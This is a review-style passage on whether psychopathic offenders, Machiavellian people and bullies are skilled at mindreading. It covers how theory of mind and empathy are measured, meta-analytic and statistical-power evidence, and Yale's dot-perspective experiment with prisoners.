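# Skilled mindreading without cooperation in psychopathy, Machiavellianism and bullying

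## What mindreading and empathy are, and how they are measured

Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to work out what other people believe, want, intend or feel. Psychologists commonly treat it as a foundation of social life. Knowing what people need makes it easier to help them, and foreseeing how they will take a remark makes it easier not to offend them. But some people who habitually lie, cheat or bully also seem to be good at mindreading. A confidence trickster, for example, has to know what the victim believes and which story the victim would like to hear. This is puzzling if understanding other minds makes people cooperative, because exploiters should then be bad at it.

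Researchers have looked for an answer mainly by studying offenders with psychopathy, people high in a trait called Machiavellianism, and children who lead bullying. The same question applies to an argument that self-aware machines would be prosocial, meaning they would act to benefit others.

A manipulator's victims may be impressed by his insight, but that impression can come as much from his charm or nerve as from any skill at mindreading. To test for that skill, researchers first have to define it, and they have had trouble with both.

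### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who is happy about a party invitation and can tell that a friend who was not invited is sad. In a variation on this example, Ruth is invited and her friend Tom is not, but Tom has not yet heard about the party. When Ruth realises that he does not know, she is using cognitive theory of mind, which deals with beliefs, knowledge and intentions. When she works out that the news will hurt him, she is using affective theory of mind, which deals with emotions. She can do both without feeling anything in response. If her own pleasure fades at the thought of his disappointment, she is experiencing affective empathy, a feeling that matches or responds to someone else's.

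Suppose Ruth dislikes Tom. She waits until lunch, when everyone is listening, and asks him what he is wearing to the party. The question hurts him only because she has correctly judged what he does not know and how he will take it, and affective empathy might have stopped her from asking it.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, warn against confusing affective theory of mind with affective empathy. Affective theory of mind is a judgement about another person's emotion, which can be right or wrong, while affective empathy is a reaction to that emotion, which can be strong, weak or absent. Showing that someone lacks the reaction therefore doesn't show that they misjudge the emotion.

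*Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two parts of affective empathy, emotional contagion (catching another person's mood) and empathic concern (caring how that person fares). For example, an airline passenger upset by a crying baby has caught the baby's distress but may only want to change seats.

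Cognitive empathy means understanding another person's state of mind. It overlaps heavily with theory of mind, and researchers define it differently. Song and colleagues include thoughts and intentions, while *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) limits it to emotions. More importantly, bullying researchers have mostly measured empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with tasks, as Imuta and colleagues point out. Two studies can therefore appear to disagree about the same ability when one uses people's descriptions of themselves and the other uses their performance on a task.

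Ability, or what people can do when asked, also differs from propensity, or what they do unprompted. Ruth may be able to see that Tom does not know about the party, yet never think about whether he knows.

### Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and bullying

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. People have these traits to varying degrees, so the line between a psychopath and everyone else is partly a matter of convention. Song and colleagues collect prevalence estimates of 1% to 4.5% for adults in general and 10% to 35% for offenders or prisoners.

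The standard measure of psychopathy in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person and rates 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. In the United States, a score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. The items fall into two factors. Factor 1 covers interpersonal traits (manipulation, pathological lying) and emotional ones (callousness, shallow feeling). Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle and a record of antisocial behaviour. Two people can therefore have similar totals but different traits, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same social insight from a manipulative liar as from an impulsive person with a long criminal record.

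The PCL-R also scores lack of empathy directly, so a finding that psychopathic offenders have little empathy is partly true by definition. The definition does not cover how well they read minds.

Some researchers object to the weight that the checklist gives to crime. Skeem and Cooke argued in 2010 that antisocial behaviour may be a consequence of psychopathy, and that a conviction is different from a callous inclination. Patrick and colleagues had proposed another scheme in 2009, consisting of boldness (social dominance and emotional resilience), meanness (aggressive competitiveness without regard for others) and disinhibition (poor control of impulses and emotions). The PCL-R does not explicitly assess boldness, and critics doubt that it belongs to psychopathy at all. Studies of "psychopathy" may therefore describe rather different people, depending on whether they include bold people.

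Researchers who study children and adolescents use the term callous-unemotional traits for low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion. Most persistent offenders, young or old, do not fit the psychopathic pattern. Chang and colleagues cite estimates that half to two thirds of male prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from repeated rule-breaking, impulsiveness and aggression. Psychopathy is much rarer. A useful study therefore compares psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners as well as with the public, to separate the effect of psychopathy from that of a criminal life.

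Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines a cynical view of people with a readiness to manipulate them for gain. The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis named it after the Renaissance political writer, and in 1970 they published the 20-item Mach-IV, which became the standard questionnaire. Respondents score higher if they agree, for instance, that saying whatever pleases people is the surest way to manage them, and if they disagree that honesty is always the best policy. The scale measures attitudes, so a high scorer may still be bad at manipulating people. Researchers often study Machiavellianism together with psychopathy and narcissism, as the Dark Triad, because the three traits overlap.

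Bullying is goal-directed aggression, typically repeated, against someone with less power. It includes blows, insults, and indirect attacks such as exclusion and rumours. Other people are present in up to 85% of episodes, so dividing children into bullies and victims leaves out most of the participants. In 1996 Salmivalli and colleagues described six roles. The ringleader bully starts and leads the attack, the assistant joins in, and the reinforcer laughs or cheers. The other three roles are the victim, the defender, who shields or consoles the victim, and the outsider, who sees what is happening and stays out of it. Many later studies merge assistants and reinforcers into a single group of followers, and some add bully-victims, who bully some children and are bullied by others.

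Ringleaders matter for the question about mindreading because a child who organises a classmate's exclusion has to foresee how the victim will react and whether the others will go along. Lashing out takes little insight into anyone. A study that counts everyone who joins in the bullying as a bully cannot test whether ringleaders are skilled at mindreading.

### Tests that set a problem

One of the earliest tests of mindreading is the false-belief task, best known as a puppet show. Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look. A child who names the ball's real location has confused his own knowledge with hers. In her review of the tests used in psychiatry, *What Do You Have in Mind?*, Eddy (2019) reports that children usually give the right answer aloud from about the age of four. The task isolates cognitive theory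 of mind rather well, but it is nearly useless for telling healthy adults apart because almost all of them pass (a ceiling effect). An adult offender who passes has therefore shown only the ability of a typical five-year-old.

The psychologist Francesca Happé wrote her Strange Stories as a harder test of mindreading. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (Hao and Liu, 2016) used one about a double bluff. The Red army has captured a soldier of the Blue army and wants to know whether his side's tanks are by the sea or in the mountains. His captors are sure that he will lie, but he tells them truthfully that the tanks are in the mountains. The participant has to explain why, which requires seeing that the soldier expects disbelief and hopes to send the enemy to the sea. Other stories involve sarcasm, persuasion or white lies. Reading comprehension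 and general intelligence also affect the score, which is a weakness of the method, and a written story gives the reader no tone of voice to interpret.

Faux pas stories test cognitive and affective theory of mind together. In one story, Kim has baked an apple pie for her uncle. As she carries it out to him, he says that he loves pies, except apple ones. The tester asks whether anyone said something awkward, why it was awkward, and whether the uncle knew what kind of pie it was. To answer fully, a participant must recognise that the uncle did not know (cognitive) and that Kim would be disappointed (affective). But someone who has learned manners as a set of rules could do quite well by applying the rule that one does not criticise a host's food, without thinking about anyone's mind.

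The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) comes closer to ordinary life. Participants watch a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party. The film stops at intervals for multiple-choice questions such as "What is Betty feeling?" or "What is Cliff thinking?" A participant who answers wrongly may read too much into a character, read too little, or ignore mental states and choose a physical cause. Researchers can therefore distinguish a suspicious viewer from an inattentive one. However, the characters don't react to the viewer, who has nothing to gain or lose by reading them correctly.

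The most popular and most disputed test for adults is Reading the Mind in the Eyes. It shows 36 photographs of the eye region of a face, each with four words, and the participant picks the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. For one photograph, the target answer is "distrustful". More than 1,500 studies have used the test.

The main objection to the Eyes test is that it measures how well people recognise emotions in faces, which may be a different skill from mindreading. Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, tested this with 19 autistic adults and 23 adults without autism. They matched the groups for alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions that is common in autistic people and linked to trouble reading facial expressions. The groups scored almost the same on the Eyes test, 26.3 and 26.7 out of 36,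 but the autistic group scored clearly lower on the MASC, 31.2 against 35.7 out of 45. When the researchers regrouped everyone by alexithymia, people with severe alexithymia did worse on the Eyes test (24.7 against 27.4) but no worse on the MASC.

The sample was small, and Oakley and colleagues concede that recognising an emotion could count as a simple form of mindreading. If so, the Eyes test measures something relevant but narrow. Either way, a person's score does not show how well they reason about beliefs and intentions.

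A second problem is the answer key. The photographs came from magazines, and nobody knows what the people in them were really thinking. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* that the test's creators chose the words themselves and checked them on 225 people in Britain. They kept an item if at least half of the group picked the intended word and no more than a quarter picked the same wrong one, so the "correct" answer is the one that was popular with that group. In a study in China, more than 60% of participants chose a different word for one photograph, and the researchers changed the key. Higgins and colleagues also examined nine large samples and found that the 36 items did not form a coherent measure of a single ability.

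The test also depends partly on vocabulary. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found that scores on a short form of the test were strongly related to vocabulary. A participant who does not know the word "despondent" will struggle to choose it, however good he is at reading faces. The four answer options also make the test much easier. In a version where people gave their own answers, only about 40% of the answers matched even the positive or negative tone of the target, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

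Researchers keep using the Eyes test for practical reasons. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, a 2026 study of how people interpret language, used it despite acknowledging the criticisms, because ordinary adults' scores do not cluster at the maximum and because they correlate with scores on another mindreading test. Some alternatives look more reliable. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) pooled evidence on 27 tasks, including their internal consistency, which is how strongly the items of a test correlate with one another. The usual minimum is 0.70. In people without a diagnosis, the Eyes test averaged 0.65, the MASC 0.78 and the faux pas stories 0.89, though the last two figures come from few studies. Low consistency adds noise that can hide a real difference between groups,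 so finding no difference on the Eyes test is weak evidence that two groups read minds equally well.

All five tests also prompt people to think about mental states. Asking viewers what Cliff is thinking directs their attention to his thoughts, so the score reflects their ability to mindread but not their propensity to do it unprompted. Eddy reviewed twelve popular measures and judged that probably only one captures spontaneous mindreading. In that test, participants watch animated triangles, one of which seems to coax the other out of a box, and describe what they see. Other researchers track where people look during a false-belief scene, or test whether a bystander's viewpoint interferes with a person's own count of dots on a wall.

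### Why a questionnaire is not a test of skill

The most common empathy questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Respondents rate how well 28 statements describe them, covering perspective-taking, concern for others, distress when others are distressed, and involvement with fictional characters. One perspective-taking statement is about trying to see everyone's side of a disagreement before deciding. Because it is about effort, people who try hard may rate themselves highly even if they misread others. A skilled manipulator may truthfully give a low rating because they see no reason to consider everyone's side.

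Other questionnaires ask people how good they are at reading others. People may not know, because somebody who regularly misreads others will often miss the evidence of it. Sunahara and colleagues suggest another reason why self-ratings don't match performance: when people describe themselves in general, they draw on settled beliefs about what they are like, and those beliefs may have little to do with how they perform on a given occasion.

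The size of the mismatch is well established. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1, and an r of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relation. When r is positive, high scores on one measure tend to go with high scores on the other, and when it is negative, they tend to go with low scores. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of .12 means that one measure accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the other.

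Hall and colleagues obtained that .12 in 2009 as the average correlation between people's ratings of their own empathy and their performance on tasks. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-rated cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in task performance. Ratings of affective empathy predicted performance at least as well, although they aren't meant to measure cognitive empathy. Sunahara and colleagues then tested whether earlier studies had missed a stronger link by combining different kinds of empathy and different levels of task. They analyzed these separately in three datasets with 2,376 people and still found little evidence of a stronger link.

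Questionnaires are still useful for things only the respondent can report, such as whether another person's distress upsets them. But people may adjust even these answers to sound good, and Eddy says this can be a problem in forensic groups, including prisoners.

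## Offenders with psychopathy on tests of understanding other minds

For years, most researchers who gave mindreading tests to psychopathic offenders reported that the offenders did about as well as other prisoners. Many concluded that mindreading is intact in psychopathy, but their studies were too small to show it.

### Stories and photographs

In *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, Blair and colleagues (1996) gave 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders Happé's stories, which include double bluffs and white lies. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The psychopathic offenders also did significantly better than the most able autistic adults whom Happé had tested, so a severe problem with mindreading is unlikely. The comparison with other offenders is less informative, because if prisoners in general read minds poorly, psychopathic prisoners could match them and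 still do worse than the public.

*Theory of mind and psychopathy* (Richell, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), which Blair also worked on, used the Eyes test because earlier tests might have been too easy. The researchers had reason to expect men with psychopathy to fail it, because the test activates the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear, and other research suggested that the amygdala works abnormally in psychopathy. From 200 men in three institutions in the London area, they picked 19 who scored at least 30 on the psychopathy checklist and 18 who scored 20 or less. The groups were similar in age and reasoning ability. The men had no time limit and could look up any word in a glossary, which should have made the test depend less on vocabulary.

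The psychopathic men averaged 23.9 out of 36 and the others 26.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. Richell and colleagues concluded that the groups had done equally well. They suggested that other brain regions might have taken over the amygdala's role as the psychopathic men grew up.

But the scores do not show that the groups did equally well. On average, the psychopathic men scored about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) lower than the others. Eight of the 19 psychopathic men, but only three of the 18 others, scored at or below 21.9, the average for a group of autistic adults in earlier research. Neither difference was significant, but with so few men even a substantial difference could easily fail to reach significance. The 95% confidence interval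 for the difference in average scores (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about one point in favour of the psychopathic men to almost six points against them. The study therefore could not rule out a deficit larger than the 4.3 points by which the autistic group had trailed the general public.

### Noticing a faux pas

Neither team had tested anyone outside an institution. Dolan and Fullam (2004), in *Theory of mind and mentalizing ability in antisocial personality disorders*, thought it premature to call mindreading intact without a comparison group from outside. They recruited 89 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and 20 healthy men who worked in support jobs at prisons and secure hospitals. They used a short version of the psychopathy checklist to divide the offenders into a psychopathic group of 30 and a non-psychopathic group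 of 59.

Nearly everyone passed the false-belief tasks, including a harder kind about what one person thinks another person believes. On the harder kind, 97% of the psychopathic offenders and 95% of the staff answered correctly. The men then heard ten faux pas stories, and psychopathic offenders noticed the blunder in 8.7 of them on average, compared with 8.4 for staff.

The groups differed on two questions about the minds of the people in each story, one about the person who made the remark and one about the person who heard it. Staff averaged 8.3 on both questions. Psychopathic offenders averaged 6.4 on one and 4.9 on the other, and the remaining offenders did no better, with 6.2 and 4.7. (The article's text and table are inconsistent about which scores concern the speaker and which the listener.) Both groups of offenders also did worse than staff on a question about how the characters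 might have felt.

Dolan and Fullam suspected that the offenders understood the blunder but did not care about its effect. Most of the offenders justified their answers in flat, literal terms, such as that the speaker simply thought the curtains were disgusting. Dolan and Fullam may be right, but an offender who could not work out the listener's feelings might well have said the same thing. Paying participants for correct answers would help to separate the two explanations, because it would give an indifferent man a reason to try.

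On either explanation, psychopathy did not set these men apart from other violent offenders. The non-psychopathic offenders did worse than both the staff and the psychopathic offenders on photographs of whole faces showing basic emotions. However, the two offender groups differed only modestly in psychopathy. The psychopathic group averaged 19.2 on the checklist and the other group 14.2, so many of the "non-psychopathic" men had a fair number of psychopathic traits.

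### Separating mindreading from reading

In *Theory of Mind, Social Desirability, and Unlikely Symptom Reporting in Offenders*, Nentjes, Bernstein and colleagues (2015) used eight stories that required an inference about somebody's mind and eight that required an inference about a physical event, to separate mindreading from general comprehension. If psychopathy impairs mindreading in particular, psychopathic offenders should fall behind mainly on the stories about minds.

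The participants were 42 psychopathic offenders and 40 other offenders, nearly all from Dutch forensic hospitals, and 26 men from the general population. Offenders counted as psychopathic if they scored at least 25 on the checklist, in line with European practice. The three groups averaged 8.1, 9.0 and 9.6 out of 16 on the mental stories, and 8.1, 8.7 and 9.5 on the physical stories. The psychopathic men were about as far behind on the physical stories, which had nothing to do with minds, as on the mental ones. They also had the lowest average IQ, 94.9 against 96.4 for other offenders and 101.2 for the public.

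Nentjes and colleagues adjusted the scores for IQ, reading speed and other characteristics and found no significant difference between the groups. The adjusted averages on the mental stories were 8.2 for psychopathic offenders and 9.2 for each of the other groups. This one-point gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation and, again, might be real even though it was not significant. The test was also unreliable. When 14 offenders took it again a month later, their two scores on the mental stories correlated at only .51. Dividing the offenders by their interpersonal and emotional traits (Factor 1) or by their impulsive and antisocial traits (Factor 2) revealed nothing further.

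The study also offers limited evidence of how offenders may use their understanding of other minds. The clearest pattern was that, among good mindreaders, those with many antisocial traits claimed fewer virtues and reported more bizarre and improbable psychiatric symptoms. Among poor mindreaders, antisocial traits made no difference to either. Nentjes and colleagues had expected good mindreaders to present themselves favourably, at least if they had few antisocial traits. Most of the men were in treatment settings. Nentjes and colleagues suggest that some stressed their need for help because they realised such reports can sway clinicians, but doubt that the exaggeration was always deliberate.

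### What the combined studies show

Reviewers have reached opposite conclusions from much the same research. Ismaili's master's thesis, *A Systematic Review of Theory of Mind Abilities in Psychopathy* (2021), covered 24 studies of adults and found mostly support for intact mindreading. Song and colleagues (2023) concluded that mindreading is impaired. They used a meta-analysis, which averages the sizes of the differences across many studies, so a small shortfall can count for a lot if it recurs. A reviewer who goes by statistical significance would treat the 2.4-point gap on the Eyes test as support for intact mindreading, whereas in a meta-analysis the same gap counts towards impairment.

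Song and colleagues combined 42 studies, published between 1996 and 2022, that measured mindreading with tasks rather than questionnaires. Across the 7,463 participants, people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (r = −0.126, 95% interval −0.168 to −0.083).

Squaring the correlation of −0.126 gives 0.016, so psychopathic traits account for about 1.6% of the variation in scores. For two equal-sized groups, one with more of these traits and one with fewer, the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts the correlation into a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations. If we draw one person at random from each group, the person with fewer psychopathic traits will have the better score in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Song and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.5 for schizophrenia, which would correspond to about 79% of pairs. They therefore describe the problem as modest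 and not as a core feature of psychopathy.

The association is small but fairly robust. Removing outlying results reduced it only to −0.113. Researchers often worry that journals have published the striking results and left out the dull ones, but a standard correction for missing studies made the association stronger, at −0.164. The results did vary between studies by much more than chance would explain, so the average may hide real differences between groups of people or between tests. Song and colleagues looked for such differences by splitting the studies in several ways:

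| Studies included | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |
| Community samples | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| Psychopathy rated by a clinician | −0.123 | −0.213 to −0.034 |
| Psychopathy measured by questionnaire | −0.129 | −0.175 to −0.083 |
| Cognitive theory of mind | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
| Affective theory of mind | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |
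| Eyes test | −0.134 | −0.199 to −0.070 |
| Other tasks | −0.122 | −0.173 to −0.070 |

The first row is the most relevant to offenders, and its interval includes zero, so the evidence for an association is weakest for the people whose mindreading is in dispute. The association may still hold in prison, because the estimates for institutions and for the community did not differ significantly. The first row also covers adolescents in psychiatric hospitals, as well as offenders. The interval for clinician-rated psychopathy excludes zero, but several of those studies compared psychopathic offenders with people outside prison, so some of the difference may come from a criminal life or from imprisonment. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a review of 66 studies of empathy in people assessed with the psychopathy checklists, offers no better estimate, because the studies reported their results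 too inconsistently for a meta-analysis.

The clearest evidence of impairment therefore comes from ordinary volunteers, few of whom would count as psychopaths. The link between psychopathy scores and poor performance in this group may have other explanations. Some people may do worse on the tests because their verbal skills are weaker, which simple correlations do not adjust for. Careless answering could also contribute, because someone who ticks answers at random will get many test questions wrong and will also agree with some callous statements that most people reject, which raises their psychopathy score.

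Song and colleagues found similar results for cognitive and affective tasks, which is surprising because Blair and others had proposed that psychopathic people have trouble working out emotions but can work out beliefs and intentions quite well. That would explain how someone could be cold and still deceive people. Song and colleagues suggest that manipulators with psychopathic traits may instead rely on assumptions about what people think, or on shallow flattery, without understanding their targets. A swindler who tells the same flattering story to a hundred people needs only a few of them to believe it, and he may never have understood what any of them was thinking. The tests cannot confirm this idea because they did not measure whether anyone's manipulation worked.

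It is also unclear which psychopathic traits matter for mindreading. Song and colleagues found a stronger association for interpersonal and emotional traits (−0.130) than for impulsive and antisocial ones (−0.112), but the difference, while statistically significant, was tiny. Ismaili had found the reverse pattern. People high in the interpersonal and emotional traits had intact or even superior mindreading, while those high in the antisocial traits had poorer mindreading. A more recent study, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, also linked antisocial traits to trouble understanding other people's perspectives, and it linked callousness to trouble sharing their feelings.

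### Why "no difference" proves so little

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Song and colleagues calculated that, for an association as small as the one they found, the median power of the studies was about 22%. So even if psychopathic traits slightly impair mindreading, a typical study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. We should therefore expect a long run of studies reporting no significant difference, whether the impairment is slight or absent.

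To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 388 participants with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, or about 490 with the more usual two-tailed test. Blair and colleagues had 50, which gave them roughly a 14% chance of detecting a gap that size. Richell and colleagues compared men from opposite ends of the checklist, so they could reasonably hope for a larger gap. But even if the true gap was half a standard deviation, as it was in their sample, a study of 37 men would detect it only about a third of the time.

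To show that mindreading is intact, researchers would need a different kind of study. They would first have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, they would need more than 400 people in each group, far more psychopathic offenders than any of these teams tested.

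### A result in the other direction

One recent study seems to support the idea that callous people are better than average at mindreading. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025) showed the dinner-party film to 92 healthy adults (64 women, average age 20), who also filled in a questionnaire about boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Gillespie, who also worked on the meta-analysis with Abu-Akel, expected psychopathic traits to go with worse performance.

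Gillespie and Abu-Akel found the opposite for meanness. The average participant made 10.6 errors on 45 questions. After adjustment for sex, estimated IQ and autistic traits, a person who was one standard deviation higher in meanness made about 1.7 fewer errors. Participants higher in meanness made fewer errors about thoughts and intentions in particular, and they were less likely to over-mentalize, or read too much into a character. The researchers link this to a general lack of alertness to social and emotional signals in psychopathy. If they are right, a callous viewer may judge some situations better because he isn't looking for hidden meanings. However, an earlier study of adolescents found more over-mentalizing in those with callous traits.

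The meanness scores are also oddly high. The scale has 19 items worth 0 to 3 points each, so the maximum is 57, and this group of mostly young women averaged 44. In two studies of how people's pupils react to emotional material, the averages were 12.6 (*As Far as the Eye Can See*) and 17.5 (*A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*). Gillespie and Abu-Akel's participants also had unusually high disinhibition scores, but their boldness scores were slightly low.

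Gillespie and Abu-Akel noticed that their averages were high and pointed to another community sample with similar ones, including 35.8 for meanness. But that sample averaged 49.3 for boldness, against 26.1 in theirs, probably because the other researchers scored each item from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3. Subtracting one point per item lowers that sample's averages to about 30 for boldness and 17 for meanness, which are ordinary values, but the scoring difference does not explain the average of 44.

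A simpler explanation is that somebody scored the meanness scale backwards. Subtracting 44 from 57 gives 13, which is close to the usual average. If the scale was reversed, meaner participants would have made more errors, as the meta-analysis would predict. The published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out, so until someone checks the original answers, the study is weak support for superior mindreading. Even if the scoring is correct, the result comes from a single sample of students and other volunteers and may not apply to offenders.

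### Intact, slightly impaired or superior?

"Intact" is a fair description of psychopathic offenders' mindreading if it means that they have no gross deficit. When a tester asks them to, they can follow a false belief, explain a double bluff about as well as other prisoners, and spot a faux pas as often as prison staff do. Many lies require no more than these abilities. But nobody has shown that psychopathic offenders read minds as well as other people, and the combined evidence makes a slight impairment more likely than exact equality, at least for psychopathic traits in the general population. For people in prisons and hospitals, the evidence is consistent with anything from no impairment to one slightly larger than the effect size of 0.21 that Song and colleagues cite for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

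The same range allows more psychopathic people at most a slight average advantage in mindreading. At its most favourable end, a correlation of 0.023, the more psychopathic person would do better in about 51% of pairs. On the overall estimate, the more psychopathic person still does better in about 43% of pairs, so there must be many callous people who read minds well. Someone deceived by one of them may be right about that person's insight but wrong to think it typical. Victims are also more likely to remember a manipulator who succeeded than one who failed. Researchers who recruit in prisons may instead see too few skilled manipulators, because the most skilful may avoid getting caught.

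## Prisoners who take another's viewpoint only when asked

Nearly all of those studies measured only what offenders can do when a tester asks. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers of Yale University published an experiment on whether psychopathic prisoners take another person's viewpoint when they have no reason to. The researchers tested 106 male prisoners in Connecticut. According to The Atlantic's *How Psychopaths See the World* (2018), 22 of the men were psychopathic, 28 were not, and the rest fell in between.

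### Counting dots from two positions

Drayton and colleagues used the dot perspective task, which Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010. In a typical trial, the screen first shows the word YOU or HE, which tells the participant whose view to judge. It then shows a digit, such as 2, followed by a picture of a room. A human figure, the avatar, stands in the middle of the room and faces a side wall. One dot is on the wall in front of him and another is on the wall behind him, so the participant can see two dots and the avatar only one. The participant should press the key for "yes" if the prompt was YOU, because the digit matches the number of dots in view, and the key for "no" if it was HE. For the prisoners, the researchers dressed the avatar in prison khakis.

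In other trials, all the dots are on the wall that the avatar faces, so the two views agree. Researchers compare response times on these consistent trials with those on the inconsistent ones. People are slower to judge the avatar's view when they can see a dot that he can't, because their own view interferes. This is called egocentric interference. They are also slower to report their own view when the avatar's differs from it, which is called altercentric interference. The second effect is more surprising because the avatar's view is irrelevant to the question. Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, put this delay at about 50 milliseconds in the original task.

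When asked to judge the avatar's view, the psychopathic prisoners could do it, and they showed the usual egocentric interference: their own view slowed them about as much as it slowed other prisoners. But when they judged their own view, the avatar's view slowed them much less than usual. According to The Atlantic, men with higher psychopathy scores were less affected by the avatar, and men who were less affected had more assault charges on their records.

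A comparison of 22 men with 28 can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. The two correlations draw on more of the men, but they are not independent of each other, because a violent record can itself raise a man's psychopathy score. The psychopathic men's "deficit" made them better at the task, because they had to report what they themselves could see and were less distracted.

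### Able to, but not inclined to

Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic men can take another's perspective but are less inclined to do so unprompted. In a Yale news release carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers said these men seem to consider other people's thoughts only when they have a specific goal.

Taking another's viewpoint only when asked, or when there is something to gain, would explain how someone can pass mindreading tests and still treat people callously. Suppose a man wants his sister to take him in. He thinks about what she knows of his debts and which story would move her, and she lets him stay. A week later he plays music at two in the morning, although she has to be up at six. He could correctly say how she felt about the noise if someone asked, but nobody does, and he has nothing to gain from thinking about it, so he doesn't.

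A weak propensity to mindread cannot explain why some people hurt others while knowing exactly how their victims feel. It also doesn't directly predict the slightly lower scores that Song and colleagues found on prompted tests, unless people with psychopathic traits also try less hard when a tester asks.

Some other findings fit this pattern. A review by Chang and colleagues, including Baskin-Sommers, reports that young people with callous traits describe their own cognitive empathy as normal or only slightly low, whereas parents and teachers see a larger problem. Parents and teachers mostly see what a child does unprompted. However, adults who find a child callous may rate him low on anything that sounds like kindness. *Psychopathy and gaze cueing* (Garofalo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people who had trouble recognising expressions such as fear did better once a tester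 told them to look at the eyes. Brain-imaging researchers have also reported responses that change with instruction, and others have asked whether Machiavellian people mindread spontaneously.

### Fast answers on the Eyes test

If psychopathic men have to mindread deliberately, they might do badly when they have little time. Nentjes, Bernstein and colleagues tested this with the Eyes test in *Examining the influence of psychopathy, hostility biases, and automatic processing* (2015). They showed the first 18 photographs for one second each and the other 18 for as long as participants wanted. The participants were 39 psychopathic offenders, 37 other offenders and 26 men from the general population. Many of them had probably also taken the story test that Nentjes and colleagues reported separately, since both papers describe 26 men from the public with the same average IQ.

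| Group | Correct after one second | Correct with unlimited viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic offenders | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Other offenders | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| General population | 61.3% | 66.9% |

The psychopathic men's scores fell by 7.2 percentage points when the photographs were brief, the public's by 5.6 and the other offenders' by 2.7. These differences between the groups were well within what chance would produce. Everyone saw the brief photographs first, so some of the drop may reflect unfamiliarity with the test.

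Nentjes and colleagues had expected the psychopathic men to do worse and offered several reasons why they did not. One second may be long enough for deliberate thought. The researchers had first tried 400 milliseconds, but the four pilot participants complained that they could not judge the faces properly. The men could also keep the image in mind after it vanished, because only the answer words replaced it and they had no time limit for studying them. Nentjes and colleagues favoured another explanation, that psychopathic people have practised reading others so much that they now do it quickly and without effort.

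That can be consistent with what Drayton and colleagues found, because "automatic" can mean either fast and effortless or happening without any intention to do it. An experienced interpreter can translate a sentence almost instantly without translating every conversation she overhears. Participants in the Eyes test have to identify a mental state on every trial, however short the exposure, so the test can show only whether they do it quickly and easily. Psychopathic men could therefore be quick mindreaders when asked but seldom read minds otherwise.

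The psychopathic men's one advantage was that, with unlimited viewing time, they recognised the most hostile eyes better than the general public did. The other offenders scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group, so this skill may have more to do with a violent life than with psychopathy.

### The objection that the avatar only directs attention

The conclusion about propensity depends on what altercentric interference measures. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in 2014 that it may not involve thinking about other minds. On her account, called submentalizing, the avatar directs attention like a signpost. If he faces left, the participant's attention moves to the left wall. If all the dots are there, counting them is easy. If one is on the right, the participant has to shift attention back to find it and answers later. This would produce the same response times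 as working out what the avatar could see.

If this is right, the psychopathic prisoners were less inclined to follow the direction a figure was facing. That could still matter socially, because people learn a lot from where others look, but it would not show that the men fail to think about other minds.

Researchers have tested the objection by replacing the avatar with an arrow, and found similar interference. *Seeing it both ways*, which defends the perspective-taking account, argues that people may read a viewpoint into an arrow, such as that of whoever put it there. This is harder to argue for a desk fan, which also produced the effect in an experiment that Gardner and Thorn describe.

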